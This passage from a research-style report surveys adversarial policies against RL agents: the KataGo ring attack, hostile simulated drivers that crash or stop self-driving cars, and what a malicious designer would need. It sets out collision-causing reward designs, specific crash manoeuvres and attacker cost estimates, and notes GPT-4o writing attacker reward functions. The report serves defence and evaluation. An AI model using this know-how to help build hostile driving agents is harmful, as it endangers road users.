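Gleave and colleagues also examined the victims' activations, which are the values that a network's internal units take as it computes an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations from other games were under that model. Activations from games against the attacker were the least probable, followed closely by those from games against the random opponent.

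Unusual activations in the network don't fully explain why the attack works. The random opponent produced activations that were almost as unusual, but it hardly ever won in two of the games. In humanoid sumo, some ordinary opponents produced activations as improbable as the random one did, so a detector that relied on this measure would raise false alarms.

### A superhuman victim

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a victim much stronger than the clumsy simulated humanoids has similar weaknesses. The victim was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations before it plays.

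The attackers placed stones and passed like any other player. During training they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal values, the same access as anyone who owns a copy of the program. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and have little to learn from, so the researchers trained it first against older, weaker versions and then against stronger ones as it improved.

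The first attack that emerged won almost on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go put the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

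The researchers then trained a new attacker against the version of KataGo protected by the extra rule. This attacker draws KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the extra rule, at a search setting of 4,096 positions per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, a far larger share than for the passing trick.

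Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move. A search that large can take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer, while a car's planner has only a fraction of a second.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. As with the runner, the players can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

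### A person copies the machine

An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the project. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

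The human version of the attack also worked better against other programs than the machine's did. Without further training, the machine attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting their moves. The human expert beat Leela Zero too, and other players have since used the ring attack against several programs. The programs shared a weakness, and a person who understood the attack could adapt its details.

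This matters on the streets because every known attacker there so far has been human. Finding a weakness may take a lot of computation, but a person might be able to exploit it after only watching some recordings. If a search found a manoeuvre that reliably confused a particular robotaxi and was simple enough to describe, people could use it without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Some manoeuvres would be too precise for a human driver to copy, though, and drivers don't have minutes to think about each move as Go players do.

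KataGo had been in heavy public use since 2019, including by many professional players, but its users were not looking for this weakness. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before.

### Are these victims unusual?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but evidence from other games makes that less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, applies the same procedure to the fighting game Street Fighter, freezing a trained policy and then training an "exploiter" against it. It compares policies trained against a single fixed opponent with policies from more elaborate schemes, such as league training, in which an agent must face a population of opponents.

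League training and similar methods made the policies harder to exploit, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them. The thesis concludes that none of the methods came close to an equilibrium, where no opponent could gain by learning more about the policy.

Policies that learn by imitation, as some driving systems do, can fail in another way. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes that such a policy may reproduce its teacher's games perfectly and still be fragile in positions the teacher never reached. An opponent can first force the game into one of those positions, wait for a mistake, and then play the winning moves. The paper therefore builds an opponent specifically to exploit the learner's errors, because games against a perfect player might never leave familiar positions.

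Self-driving vehicles can meet many unfamiliar situations on the road. Recordings of human driving contain few cases in which another motorist deliberately behaves absurdly, so a system trained to imitate those drivers has little chance to learn how a good driver would respond. Whether it then makes a mistake that an attacker could exploit depends on the system, and we can't determine that from tests in a board game.

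In both the humanoid and the Go experiments, a newly trained attacker could beat a victim that had been retrained against an earlier one.

### Driving is partly cooperative

The experiments with robots and Go suggest more generally that a policy can perform very well against nearly every opponent and still lose to one that is bad at the task itself. Nobody may notice this weakness until someone trains an opponent to exploit it. The reduction to a one-player problem doesn't require the game to be a contest, so it also applies to a frozen driving policy.

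A successful attack doesn't always expose a flaw in the victim. KataGo's defeat does, since an amateur could have beaten the same attacker, and the blinded runner shows that the victim in You Shall Not Pass was flawed too. But driving is partly cooperative, so an attacker such as the hostile pedestrian can do harm without exposing any flaw.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes self-sabotage, in which an agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game to hurt the other. In the paper's small example game, both players receive the same reward, and the attacker's option E gives both minus 1 whatever the victim does. An attacker whose only aim is to hurt the victim will always pick E, and the victim can learn nothing from this because it had no better reply.

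Their solution is to restrict the attacker. It may still try to do as much harm as possible, but only with a policy that would be the best choice for some possible partner:

$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \exists\, \pi'_{-i} \text{ such that } \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$$

$\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ are the policies of all $m$ players, and $O_i$ is the harmful objective of player $i$, the attacker. $\pi'_{-i}$ stands for policies the other players might have had, and $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of best responses to them. Option E is never a best response to any policies of the other players, so the rule excludes it. In the small game, the attacker has to exploit the victim's predictability instead. The victim can counter this by choosing between its two options with equal probability, which guarantees it an average reward of 0.5.

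The difference is clearest in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. An unrestricted saboteur can stand in front of the plates so that nobody finishes a dish. The restricted attacker found a real weakness in a policy trained by self-play, which scored 240 with a copy of itself but depended on the cooks circling each other clockwise. When the attacker moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, each cook waited for the other to move aside, and the score fell to 4.6.

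Something similar could happen between two cautious cars on a narrow street. A good driver would eventually reverse or wave the other through, so a policy that waited forever would have a fault its designers could fix.

Lauffer and colleagues also show that an unrestricted attack can reveal very little about a victim's quality. In a game where two players earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour, every victim scored 0 against an unrestricted attacker, because the attacker collected no coins. A second attacker, which looked for behaviour with which another player does well and the victim does badly, did separate the fragile policy from the sound one. Against it, a victim trained by self-play dropped from 0.98 in training to 0.16, while a victim trained with one of the paper's own methods dropped only from 0.93 to 0.84.

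But a criminal has no reason to accept the restriction, and the sabotage robotaxis have met on the street has been the plain kind. Designers can use the restricted search to find which losses they could have avoided, though they still need the unrestricted search to learn how much harm an attacker can do.

### Searches in simulated traffic

A hostile road user can't simply adopt the negative of a self-driving car's reward function as its own, as an attacker in Go can, because carmakers don't publish the reward functions they use in training.

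Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding the attackers for visible signs of failure. They use damage to the victim and delay to its task, weighting each according to the situation. The attackers see only their surroundings and learn only at the end of an episode whether the victim failed. A neural network with memory then estimates how much each earlier step contributed to that result, which gives the attackers feedback for every step.

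They tested the method in Highway-env, a simple traffic simulator that leaves out cameras and other sensors, so any failure comes from the victim's decisions. On a highway with three victims, three attackers and two other cars, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim and three attackers, it fell from 72% to 28%. These figures contradict the paper's claim that success fell to 10% or less in every scenario.

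Even so, these are large effects from cars that had no part in the victim's task. The intersection result is harder to interpret because the victim wasn't a good driver, failing more than a quarter of the time even when nobody was attacking it. There were also three attackers to one victim, so in some of the failures they may have boxed it in so tightly that no driver could have escaped.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a driving agent trained in a simulator among cars that follow fixed rules. It then trains those cars to cause failures, and tests the trained agent among them.

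Researchers have also begun to automate the design of the attack. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a language model, write several candidate reward functions for the attacker. They trained an attacker on each, had GPT-4o pick the most effective one, and fed the results back to it for the next attempt. Four rounds of this process were enough. For sumo, GPT-4o wrote a detailed reward function that encouraged good balance early in training and aggression later, whereas Gleave's team had used only a win-or-lose signal.

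A further stage looks for critical states, when a bad action harms the victim most. The attacker then earns extra reward for small changes in what the victim observes that lead to large changes in the victim's actions. This would suit an attacker who wants to be mistaken for a clumsy driver.

The complete method won 85% of games of You Shall Not Pass, compared with 51% for the older method, and succeeded in 54 to 60% of attempts in three simulated highway tasks, compared with 27 to 33%. These results probably overstate the new method's advantage. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in You Shall Not Pass with the older method, so either the victims were different or the rerun of that method was weak. Jiang and colleagues also let the attacker see everything the victim observes, which a driver in another car could not do.

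The attack's 54 to 60% success rate on the highway tasks may include failures it did not cause. In a separate test by the same team, the victims failed 39 to 43% of these tasks even when nobody tampered with their actions.

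## What would a malicious designer need, and what stands in the way?

In a published simulation, the researchers supply the three things an attacker needs: a victim to train against, a simulated environment to train in, and a body that carries out the policy's commands exactly. A malicious designer would have to obtain all three, and a defender can make most of them harder to get.

Behzadan and Munir (2019) work through many of the designer's choices in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, although they wrote for testers rather than attackers. Random or hand-written obstacles can miss the situations that a particular system handles worst, so they proposed training an opponent to look for them. Its targets include "inevitable collision states", in which the vehicle will crash no matter what it does next.

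### Choosing a goal

The designer has to express the attacker's aim as a reward, and Behzadan and Munir describe rewards for three aims.

An attacker trained to cause a direct collision receives a large bonus when it hits the victim and a small penalty at every moment for its distance from the victim. An untrained attacker rarely hits anything, so without the distance penalty it would have almost nothing to learn from.

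When the goal is a collision with a third party, the attacker gets a bonus if the victim hits something other than the attacker. The attacker is still rewarded for staying close to the victim, but it is penalized if it crashes.

To change the victim's route, the designer draws a path that the victim should follow instead of its own. The attacker's reward falls as the victim gets farther from that path and as the attacker gets farther from the victim. The attack doesn't require a crash, because the victim's collision avoidance steers it off its own route. An earlier experiment altered a drone's flight path in the same way, by threatening a collision.

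A direct collision is the simplest aim to define, but it leaves the attacker's damaged car at the scene. Behzadan and Munir treat damage to the attacker as a benefit to the victim because it makes attacks more expensive. Causing a crash with a third party may spare the attacker's car, but the attacker has to bring two vehicles it doesn't control to the same place at the same time. A diversion has to last, because a robotaxi that misses a turn still has its destination stored and can plan another route. A brief push off course may delay the passenger by only a few minutes.

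### A test on a racetrack

Behzadan and Munir tested only the direct collision. They used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and put the attacker, the victim and three ordinary computer-driven cars on one street circuit. They tested two victims. One used model-predictive control, which repeatedly calculates how the car would move over the next few seconds and picks the best manoeuvre, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning.

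The attacker needed 470 training episodes to settle on a strategy against the model-predictive driver and 890 against the learned one. Once trained, it hit the model-predictive driver after 22.4 simulated seconds on average and the learned driver after 51.3. The damage was almost the same, at 44.7% and 46.4%.

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver resists direct collisions better "in the selected environment", and their evidence supports nothing broader. The racing circuit has no pedestrians or junctions, and neither victim represents a commercial robotaxi. The ranking might also reverse if the attacker had another goal, because a driver that swerves early is hard to hit but may be easy to push off its route. Even in this test, the learned driver did worse on one measure. The attacker's best total reward was higher against it (15,400 versus 13,900), which Behzadan and Munir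 treat as a sign of weaker robustness.

The number of training episodes also depends on how the attacker learns, so a different learning method might have found the learned driver's weaknesses sooner. The experiment didn't compare this attacker with one that simply drives at the victim, so we can't tell how much of the result came from weaknesses that training uncovered and how much from the fact that a determined driver can usually ram another car.

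The test does show that this kind of attack can work on a victim that isn't a neural network. Peng and colleagues warn that their method might need a complete redesign to work on victims that follow hand-written rules. Behzadan and Munir's attacker needed no such redesign, and of the two drivers it faced, the model-predictive one failed sooner. A manufacturer therefore can't rule out trained attackers just by keeping reinforcement learning out of its cars.

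### Getting access to the victim

470 episodes is very few by the standards of machine learning. An attacker who managed 20 encounters a day with real robotaxis would need a little over three weeks. But every encounter would be an attempt to crash into one, and the police would probably stop the attacker before the training was finished. Other attackers need far more training. In one StarCraft scenario, Peng and colleagues' attackers needed 2 million episodes, or 18 million with a more conventional reward. At 20 a day, 2 million episodes would take 274 years.

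The designer needs a copy of the victim, or something close to one. The Go researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked because anyone can download it. Robotaxi companies don't hand out their driving software, and keeping it private is probably their easiest defense. Secrecy protects a driver-assistance system less, because anyone can buy the car and test it on private land.

Some striking demonstrations still depend on access an outsider would lack. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a human operator steered robots in real time by switching among prepared patterns in their camera images. The tasks included aerial delivery and ground navigation, and the experiments covered simulated and physical robots. But the researchers had full access to the victim's model when they prepared the patterns, and they inserted the patterns directly into the camera feed, which an attacker could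 do only after breaking into the system.

### Attacking with a partial view

Simulated attackers often know the position of everything around them, while a real driver can't see behind a lorry. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied how much this matters in a simple pursuit game, where the victims were predators and the attackers controlled the faster prey. They hid information from the prey at random, beyond a certain distance, or inside a forest.

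The method trains a separate policy for each number of predators the prey can see, and shares experience among these policies so that rare situations also get enough practice. The victims' performance fell to 52% of normal when information went missing at random, 56% when the prey could see only a limited distance, and 59% when a forest hid part of the map.

Oddly, the attack still worked when the attacking prey could not see the predators at all. They had learned to run to the edge of the map at top speed and stay there. The paper's other results suggest that this also exploited a weakness in the predators, although it looks more like good fleeing. Under the distance limits, the predators that the attackers had trained against caught them in fewer than 60% of games, but caught prey trained by ordinary self-play in more than 90%. The advantage disappeared against very different predators.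 When the predators followed a simple hand-written rule, the attackers did slightly worse than prey that just moved in straight lines and changed direction after collisions.

Limiting what attackers can see is therefore a weak defence, and limiting their practice against the victim is a better one, since Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers need many interactions with the victim. They also tried giving the victims several policies to switch among, which made almost no difference when the attackers could practise against all of them. When the attackers had practised against only a third of the policies, the attack lost up to 43% of its effect, although in some settings it lost nothing. However, a car fleet would need separate safety testing for every additional policy.

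### Practising on an imitation

A designer who can't get a copy of the victim can try to build one by watching it. Several recent attacks do this with little or no access to the real system, but all of them alter the victim's data, which is a different threat model from hostile driving.

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) describes an attack that uses a stand-in trained to imitate a learned traffic-light controller. A stand-in trained on data from only one approach to the junction matched the real controller's choices 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on data from every approach. The less accurate stand-in was good enough because the attacker only had to know in which direction to falsify its reports. Across five separately trained controllers, the attack raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, still far below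 the 38.9 seconds under a fixed timer.

Other work reduces the number of times an attacker must query the victim. *SEBA* (2025) does this by learning a model of the victim's surroundings and practising inside it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a stand-in trained on just 5,000 steps, and reports that its own attacks require even less knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sends the victim no queries while building its models and searching for an attack. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 40,000 recorded runs of video games, and the choice of substitute policies that produced the recordings made little difference.

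An hour of robotaxi footage may not be enough to train a hostile driver. To falsify one reading, an attacker needs to know only roughly how the victim responds at that moment. But a hostile manoeuvre lasts several seconds, and each wrong guess about the victim's response puts both cars in positions the attacker didn't plan for. The machine attacker in Go had the same trouble with unfamiliar programs.

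Recordings of robotaxis also come mostly from ordinary traffic, so a stand-in will be least accurate in the strange situations that an attacker wants to create. A search against the stand-in may find weaknesses that the real car doesn't have. The designer would learn this only by trying the attack on the street.

### Does an attack on one system work on another?

A designer without access to a particular car might train an attack against a different system and hope it also works on the car. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tested this with a simulated robot that had to load two boxes onto a cart. A simulated person moved around on the other side of a road that neither could cross, so the person could affect the robot only by being visible.

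The robots had trained beside a person who took random steps and covered little ground. The attackers learned to loiter near the edge of the map, and robots that saw them there often froze. An attacker trained against one robot could also disrupt others, and in one case it harmed another robot more than the attacker trained against that robot did. The effect varied a lot from robot to robot.

However, these robots had the same task, learning algorithm and network design, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Two companies' cars would have much less in common. Successive versions of one company's software are more alike, so an attack might still work after an update that wasn't meant to stop it.

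Lim and Soh also found that the attackers no longer had any clear effect when the robots had trained beside a person who walked in longer stretches and covered more of the map. This defense required no knowledge of the attack. However, Lim and Soh caution that such wide coverage may be impossible in more complex surroundings, which include city streets.

Attacks that alter images seem to carry over better. In 2017, Huang and colleagues found that these attacks weakened as the attacker knew less about the victim, and that they weakened more when moved between training algorithms than between policies trained by the same algorithm. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports losses of up to 90% when an attacker moved to a different video game. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), Kalra, Patil and colleagues attacked robots that had learned by imitation. Image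 changes prepared without access to the victim reduced its success by as much as 88%, 99% and 100% on three handling tasks.

There is less evidence on whether hostile behaviour developed against one system works against others, and what exists is less encouraging to an attacker. The Go attacker rarely beat programs other than KataGo, and Peng and colleagues left the question for future work.

### Computing power and skill

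The computing needed to train an attacker varies enormously. Ma and colleagues' attackers trained in 25 to 46 minutes on average, depending on the algorithm, or 2.39% of the time their victims had needed. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training would have taken more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor of a type common at the time. The attacker that captures rings of stones used about 14% as much, or roughly 2,000 days. That is expensive for a vandal, but a company could rent many processors and finish in weeks. Computing power therefore seems a smaller obstacle than access to the victim.

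A malicious designer also needs expertise, though general AI models have begun to reduce how much. Writing reward functions for an attacker normally takes an expert who understands the task, but GPT-4o wrote them for Jiang and colleagues in a process that took only 32 calls to the model. Even without the researchers' added search for critical moments, attackers using these rewards succeeded in 51 to 53% of attempts on three simulated highway tasks, compared with 27 to 41% for two earlier methods with goals designed by people.

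This shows that a language model can take over one skilled step. Specialists set up the victims, the simulator and the training, and no beginners took part, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner could carry out the whole attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models write much better code, so the result probably understates the help available now. But no language model can give the designer a robotaxi company's private software.

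### Giving the attacker a body

An attacker in a simulator usually receives exact positions and speeds, and its commands take effect at once. On a road, it would need sensors to locate other road users and controls to carry out a manoeuvre on time, so the designer would first have to build much of a self-driving car.

A person could drive the car instead, following a manoeuvre that a machine had found. This would be far cheaper, but it limits the attack to moves that a human can time accurately, and the driver could later testify or be prosecuted. A small drone is cheaper than a car and carries nobody, so the need for a physical vehicle is less of an obstacle in the air.

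Peng and colleagues found that more attackers generally did more damage, but they point out that using too many makes detection more likely. Three cars that keep converging on robotaxis, as in the study's driving tests, would be much easier for a company to spot than one bad driver.

### From simulation to the road

Demontis and colleagues examined six attacks on driving systems in their survey and found that nobody had tested any of them on a real vehicle. They suggested that the price of an autonomous car, usually above $20,000, might explain this. They also wrote that no driving attack had used another agent in traffic, although Behzadan and Munir had done so in their racing simulator.

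Researchers have since tried more attacks on physical robots, with mixed results. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a printed pattern made a real robot fail in every trial, but that attacks generally work less well on physical robots than in simulation. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise and motion blur. The robot's control system also smooths its movements, and its mechanics can absorb some bad decisions. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), objects designed in a simulator with varied lighting misled a real robot with only a slight loss of effect.

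Both papers concern what the victim sees, and a designer can prepare for different lighting by varying it in the simulator. A hostile manoeuvre depends on other details, such as how hard the victim brakes, how long it takes to react and how much grip the tyres have. The designer can vary these too, but an attack that has to work across a wide range of reactions can't rely on a weakness that appears only with exact timing. Crude manoeuvres are therefore more likely to work on real roads, and a human driver could have thought of those.

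Demontis and colleagues also point out that fooling one component may not change what the whole vehicle does. They cite work in which fooling a car's object detector was not enough to alter the output of the full detection system. A policy trained against a planner alone could fail in the same way if a separate emergency-braking system activates, although some attackers may want the vehicle to brake unnecessarily.

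### The price of a traffic cone

Attacking a vehicle with a traffic cone requires no simulator, no copy of its software and no training. Training a hostile agent is therefore worthwhile only if the designer wants to do something a cone can't, or can spread the cost over many attacks. Hackers can spread their costs more easily, because sending the same malicious program to a thousand machines costs almost nothing extra. A trained driving policy is just as easy to copy, but each simultaneous attack needs its own car beside the victim.

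The likely attacker has money and a reason to target a particular fleet. Peng and colleagues imagine a competitor that wants one brand's cars to crash. A rival developer would already have the simulator, vehicles and engineers, but it would lack its competitor's software and would risk its whole business if anyone traced the attack. A robotaxi's own maker is best placed to build an attacker against it, because only the maker can practise on the real driving policy as often as it likes.

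## Can a hostile road user make a self-driving car crash or stop?

In simulation, hostile drivers have made self-driving software hit other cars, pedestrians and a concrete wall without damaging their own vehicles. Two pedestrians have stopped a simulated car by walking alongside it in flowered T-shirts. For each attack, it matters whether a careful human driver in the victim's place would have escaped.

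### A crash among the cars behind

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues ran their cruise-control attack in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with the attacker leading three other cars along a straight, crowded highway. The controller computes each car's acceleration from the movement of the car directly in front:

$$a_i = K_p\,(x_{i-1} - x_i - d) + K_v\,(v_{i-1} - v_i)$$

Here $x_i$ and $v_i$ are the position and speed of car $i$, counting back from the attacker, which is car 0, and $d$ is the distance the controller tries to keep. The constants $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly the car reacts to an error in distance and to a difference in speed. When the car in front is far enough away, the controller ignores it and returns to a set speed. The last car responds to the attacker's braking only after the cars in between have responded.

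Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues express the attacker's two objectives, a crash among the followers and none of its own, in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If $g_i$ is the gap between car $i$ and the next car back, the attacker wants

$$F\,(g_1 \le g_{\text{safe}} \;\lor\; g_2 \le g_{\text{safe}}) \;\land\; G\,(g_0 > g_{\text{safe}})$$

$F$ means "at some moment", $G$ means "at every moment", $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Without the second half of the formula, the program could brake until the next car ran into the attacker.

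The team converts the formula into a number called robustness, because a yes-or-no result would give the program very little information about how to improve a failed attack. Robustness is positive when the attacker achieves both objectives, negative when it doesn't, and close to zero when the attack only just works or only just fails. The program then searches for the throttle and brake commands that maximize this number. It sets a command every six seconds and fills in the values between them with a smooth curve so that the driving doesn't look suspicious.

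The team compared two search methods. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the commands, simulates a promising set, and updates the estimate with the result. The cross-entropy method draws sets of commands at random and gradually shifts its draws towards the kinds that scored well. With 100 simulations for each combination of speed and distance, the Bayesian search found 1,594 crashes when the cars started from rest and 1,840 when they started at a steady speed. The cross-entropy search found 369 and 869 respectively.

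If the team tested every whole-metre distance from 3 to 15 metres at all three target speeds, each search ran 3,900 simulations, and the Bayesian search succeeded in 41% and 47% of them. These percentages partly measure how well the search works, because once it has found one crash, it tests similar commands and finds many versions of the same attack. A driver who tried a single manoeuvre on the road couldn't expect the same odds.

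In the successful attacks, the attacker pulled away, the followers accelerated into the space, and the attacker then braked hard. If nobody crashed, the attacker repeated this. With the fixed braking patterns from the team's earlier work, the colliding cars differed in speed by only 6 to 9 km/h on average, although the difference reached 25 km/h in the worst crash.

Which cars crash depends on the distance between them. With one of the fixed patterns, the car behind hit the attacker in all 100 simulations at each distance setting from 2 to 4 metres. The unrestricted search worked best when the followers kept 7 to 9 metres apart, and worst from about 11 metres upwards. Higher speeds extended the range at which attacks worked.

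A careful human driver would probably have avoided these crashes by leaving a longer gap. At 25 metres a second (90 km/h), a car covers 7 metres in 0.28 seconds, so a person following at that distance would hit the car in front before reaching the brake pedal. Drivers learn to leave about two seconds, which is 50 metres at this speed. Even the longest gap in the experiment, 15 metres, gives only 0.75 seconds at the lowest speed. The cruise controllers were following too closely, at a distance their designer chose.

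Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend a distance of at least 11 metres, or one that changes with speed. Changing it with speed is better, because a car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 11 metres in only about half a second. They also argue that human drivers make worse targets for this attack, because their reactions are harder to predict and the attacker might well be the one who gets hit.

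### Causing a crash while obeying the law

Witnesses and the police may notice someone who keeps accelerating and braking hard on a highway. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for attacks that would be easier to deny. Their attacker had to obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance, avoid extreme steering or braking, and hit nobody.

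The attacks targeted two open-source systems in the CARLA driving simulator. openpilot is driver-assistance software that steers and controls speed while a person supervises, and Autoware is a more complete self-driving system. At each step, a search tries several commands for the attacker, rewinding the simulation after each one, and keeps the command that brings the victim closest to breaking a safety requirement. The seven requirements included staying in lane and responding to a car that cuts in.

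The search succeeded in 341 of 7,000 runs (about 5%), 219 against openpilot and 122 against Autoware. The victim hit another vehicle in 58% of the successful runs, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5%, and a fixed object in 7%. In the rest, it broke a requirement without hitting anything, usually by leaving its lane. Manoeuvres chosen without using the victim's responses worked in only 1.4% of tests according to the paper, although its figure of 16 successes in 700 would make the rate 2.3%.

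An attacker needs only one manoeuvre that works repeatedly, so a success rate of 5% could be enough. But these manoeuvres usually failed when the commands or the weather changed, and none crashed both openpilot and Autoware. Song and colleagues took one manoeuvre from each of 28 groups of similar attacks and added random errors of up to 5% to every command, as an imperfect human driver might. About a quarter of the attempts still worked. When the team replayed the original commands in 14 kinds of weather, the manoeuvres worked in 37% of conditions against openpilot and 23% against Autoware.

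Four of the researchers went through the driving logs to find out why the victim failed. Of the 28 groups, 13 blocked the victim's view, 10 confused its perception or prediction, and 5 exploited its planner.

In one attack, the hostile car brakes in front of openpilot and blocks its view of a bend in the road for about a second, then speeds up and turns away. openpilot uses only a short history of camera images, so it carries straight on, mounts the pavement and hits a wall. This is clearly openpilot's mistake. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have seen the bend earlier, remembered it, and slowed down while the view was blocked.

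Autoware also made a mistake that a human driver would be unlikely to make. It drove into a parked police car, which it normally stopped for. The attacker pretended to cut in and then steered away, passing close to the police car. Autoware had predicted that the attacker would turn right, and when the two vehicles were close together, it transferred this prediction to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car was about to move out of the way, and did not stop.

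Some faults were much easier to repair. In one group of attacks, Autoware failed to slow down because somebody had left a setting at zero. When the researchers changed the setting and repeated the same attack, Autoware avoided the crash.

In another case, on a wet highway with the sun overhead, the attacker cut in from a patch of dazzling reflection, and openpilot steered into the barrier. Here, openpilot was less clearly at fault. The attack worked only in that light, and a human driver might also have noticed the other car late.

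Song and colleagues also describe a real incident in which a Tesla on Autopilot steered off the road as another car passed on its left, until the Tesla's driver took over. The other driver may have been inconsiderate, but doesn't appear to have been malicious. A legal manoeuvre can therefore trigger this kind of failure outside a simulator. Testing openpilot without a driver may overstate the danger, because an attentive driver is supposed to be there to intervene, as the Tesla's driver did.

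An older search program called AV-Fuzzer could have found only seven of the 28 groups, because it gives its cars broad commands such as "change lane" and can't make them weave within a lane. D4+ varies throttle and brake freely, but only on a straight road and against controllers that receive exact distances, so it can't find failures caused by a blocked view or a mistaken prediction. It does show that cars can follow too closely to be safe from a hostile driver. The search by Song and colleagues shows that complete driving software, at least as it was in 2023, had mistakes that a lawful driver could trigger.

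### When the attacker just rams the victim

A search can also produce many crashes without finding a fault. In *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a hostile driver by reinforcement learning and tested it on a rig that combines simulated traffic with vehicle hardware. The victim was a self-driving car changing lanes to pass a slow vehicle. The attacker was already in the lane the victim was trying to enter and could only accelerate or brake. It received a reward of 1 for a collision and minus 1 otherwise.

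The attacker hit the victim in 1,392 of 1,600 tests, or 87%. Liu and colleagues sorted the tests by starting position and speed. In what they call the "crazy" zone, the attacker began far behind the victim and was not much faster, which left plenty of room to change lanes. The attacker still caused a collision in 77% of these tests by accelerating at the victim. A human driver making the same lane change would probably have been in the same danger. Liu and colleagues warn that such tests can make a safe manoeuvre look like a weakness, and that fixing the supposed weakness could hold back the car's development.

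They also trained a driver that wants to go fast and avoid collisions but underestimates risk. It treats an event with probability $p$ as if its probability were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the driver judges the probability correctly, and as $\eta$ gets smaller it underestimates the probability of likely events more. At $\eta = 0.1$ this driver caused 323 collisions, nearly all in the zone the team calls "reasonable". It collided in 69% of tests in that zone and 2.5% of tests in the "crazy" zone.

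These collisions seem more useful to a designer because they don't depend on someone aiming at the car. But the driver who caused them is not very "reasonable". With $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.003, so this driver treats a 90% chance of a crash as if it were 0.3%. The zones also classify collisions by what the attacker did. Finding out whether the victim was at fault would require replaying each test to see whether the victim could have avoided the collision by waiting or returning to its lane.

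This check becomes more important when several attackers can box the victim in. *AED* (2025) trains two or three hostile cars together in a simplified simulator of a highway and a roundabout. It looks for rear-end crashes and for collisions during left or right lane changes. The victims include a driver trained by reinforcement learning and two that plan their moves by calculation.

### Stopping a car with a cardboard box

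Stopping a self-driving car takes less skill than crashing it, as people in San Francisco and Denver have shown with traffic cones. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) was the first systematic study of how attackers can use harmless objects to exploit an overcautious planner and stop a car. In the study, the attacker could only place ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road.

The study's search program, PlanFuzz, measures how close a planner is to making a wrong decision and moves objects to bring the planner closer to making one. Stopping for a box lying off the road counts as a wrong decision, because a human driver would drive past it. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source self-driving systems, with no false alarms. The researchers also used simulation and data recorded from real vehicles to examine how an attacker could exploit these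 weaknesses.

Cautious planners are vulnerable because stopping is usually the cheaper mistake. Suppose a planner estimates a probability $p$ that driving on would hit someone. Let $H$ be the harm of hitting a person and $S$ the cost of stopping for nothing. Driving on has an expected cost of $pH$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)S$. The car should therefore stop whenever

$$p > \frac{S}{S + H}$$

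If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when the risk of hitting someone reaches about 1 in 10,000. An attacker can then stop the car by creating a scene that looks only very slightly dangerous. This threshold works well in ordinary traffic, where nobody is creating such scenes on purpose.

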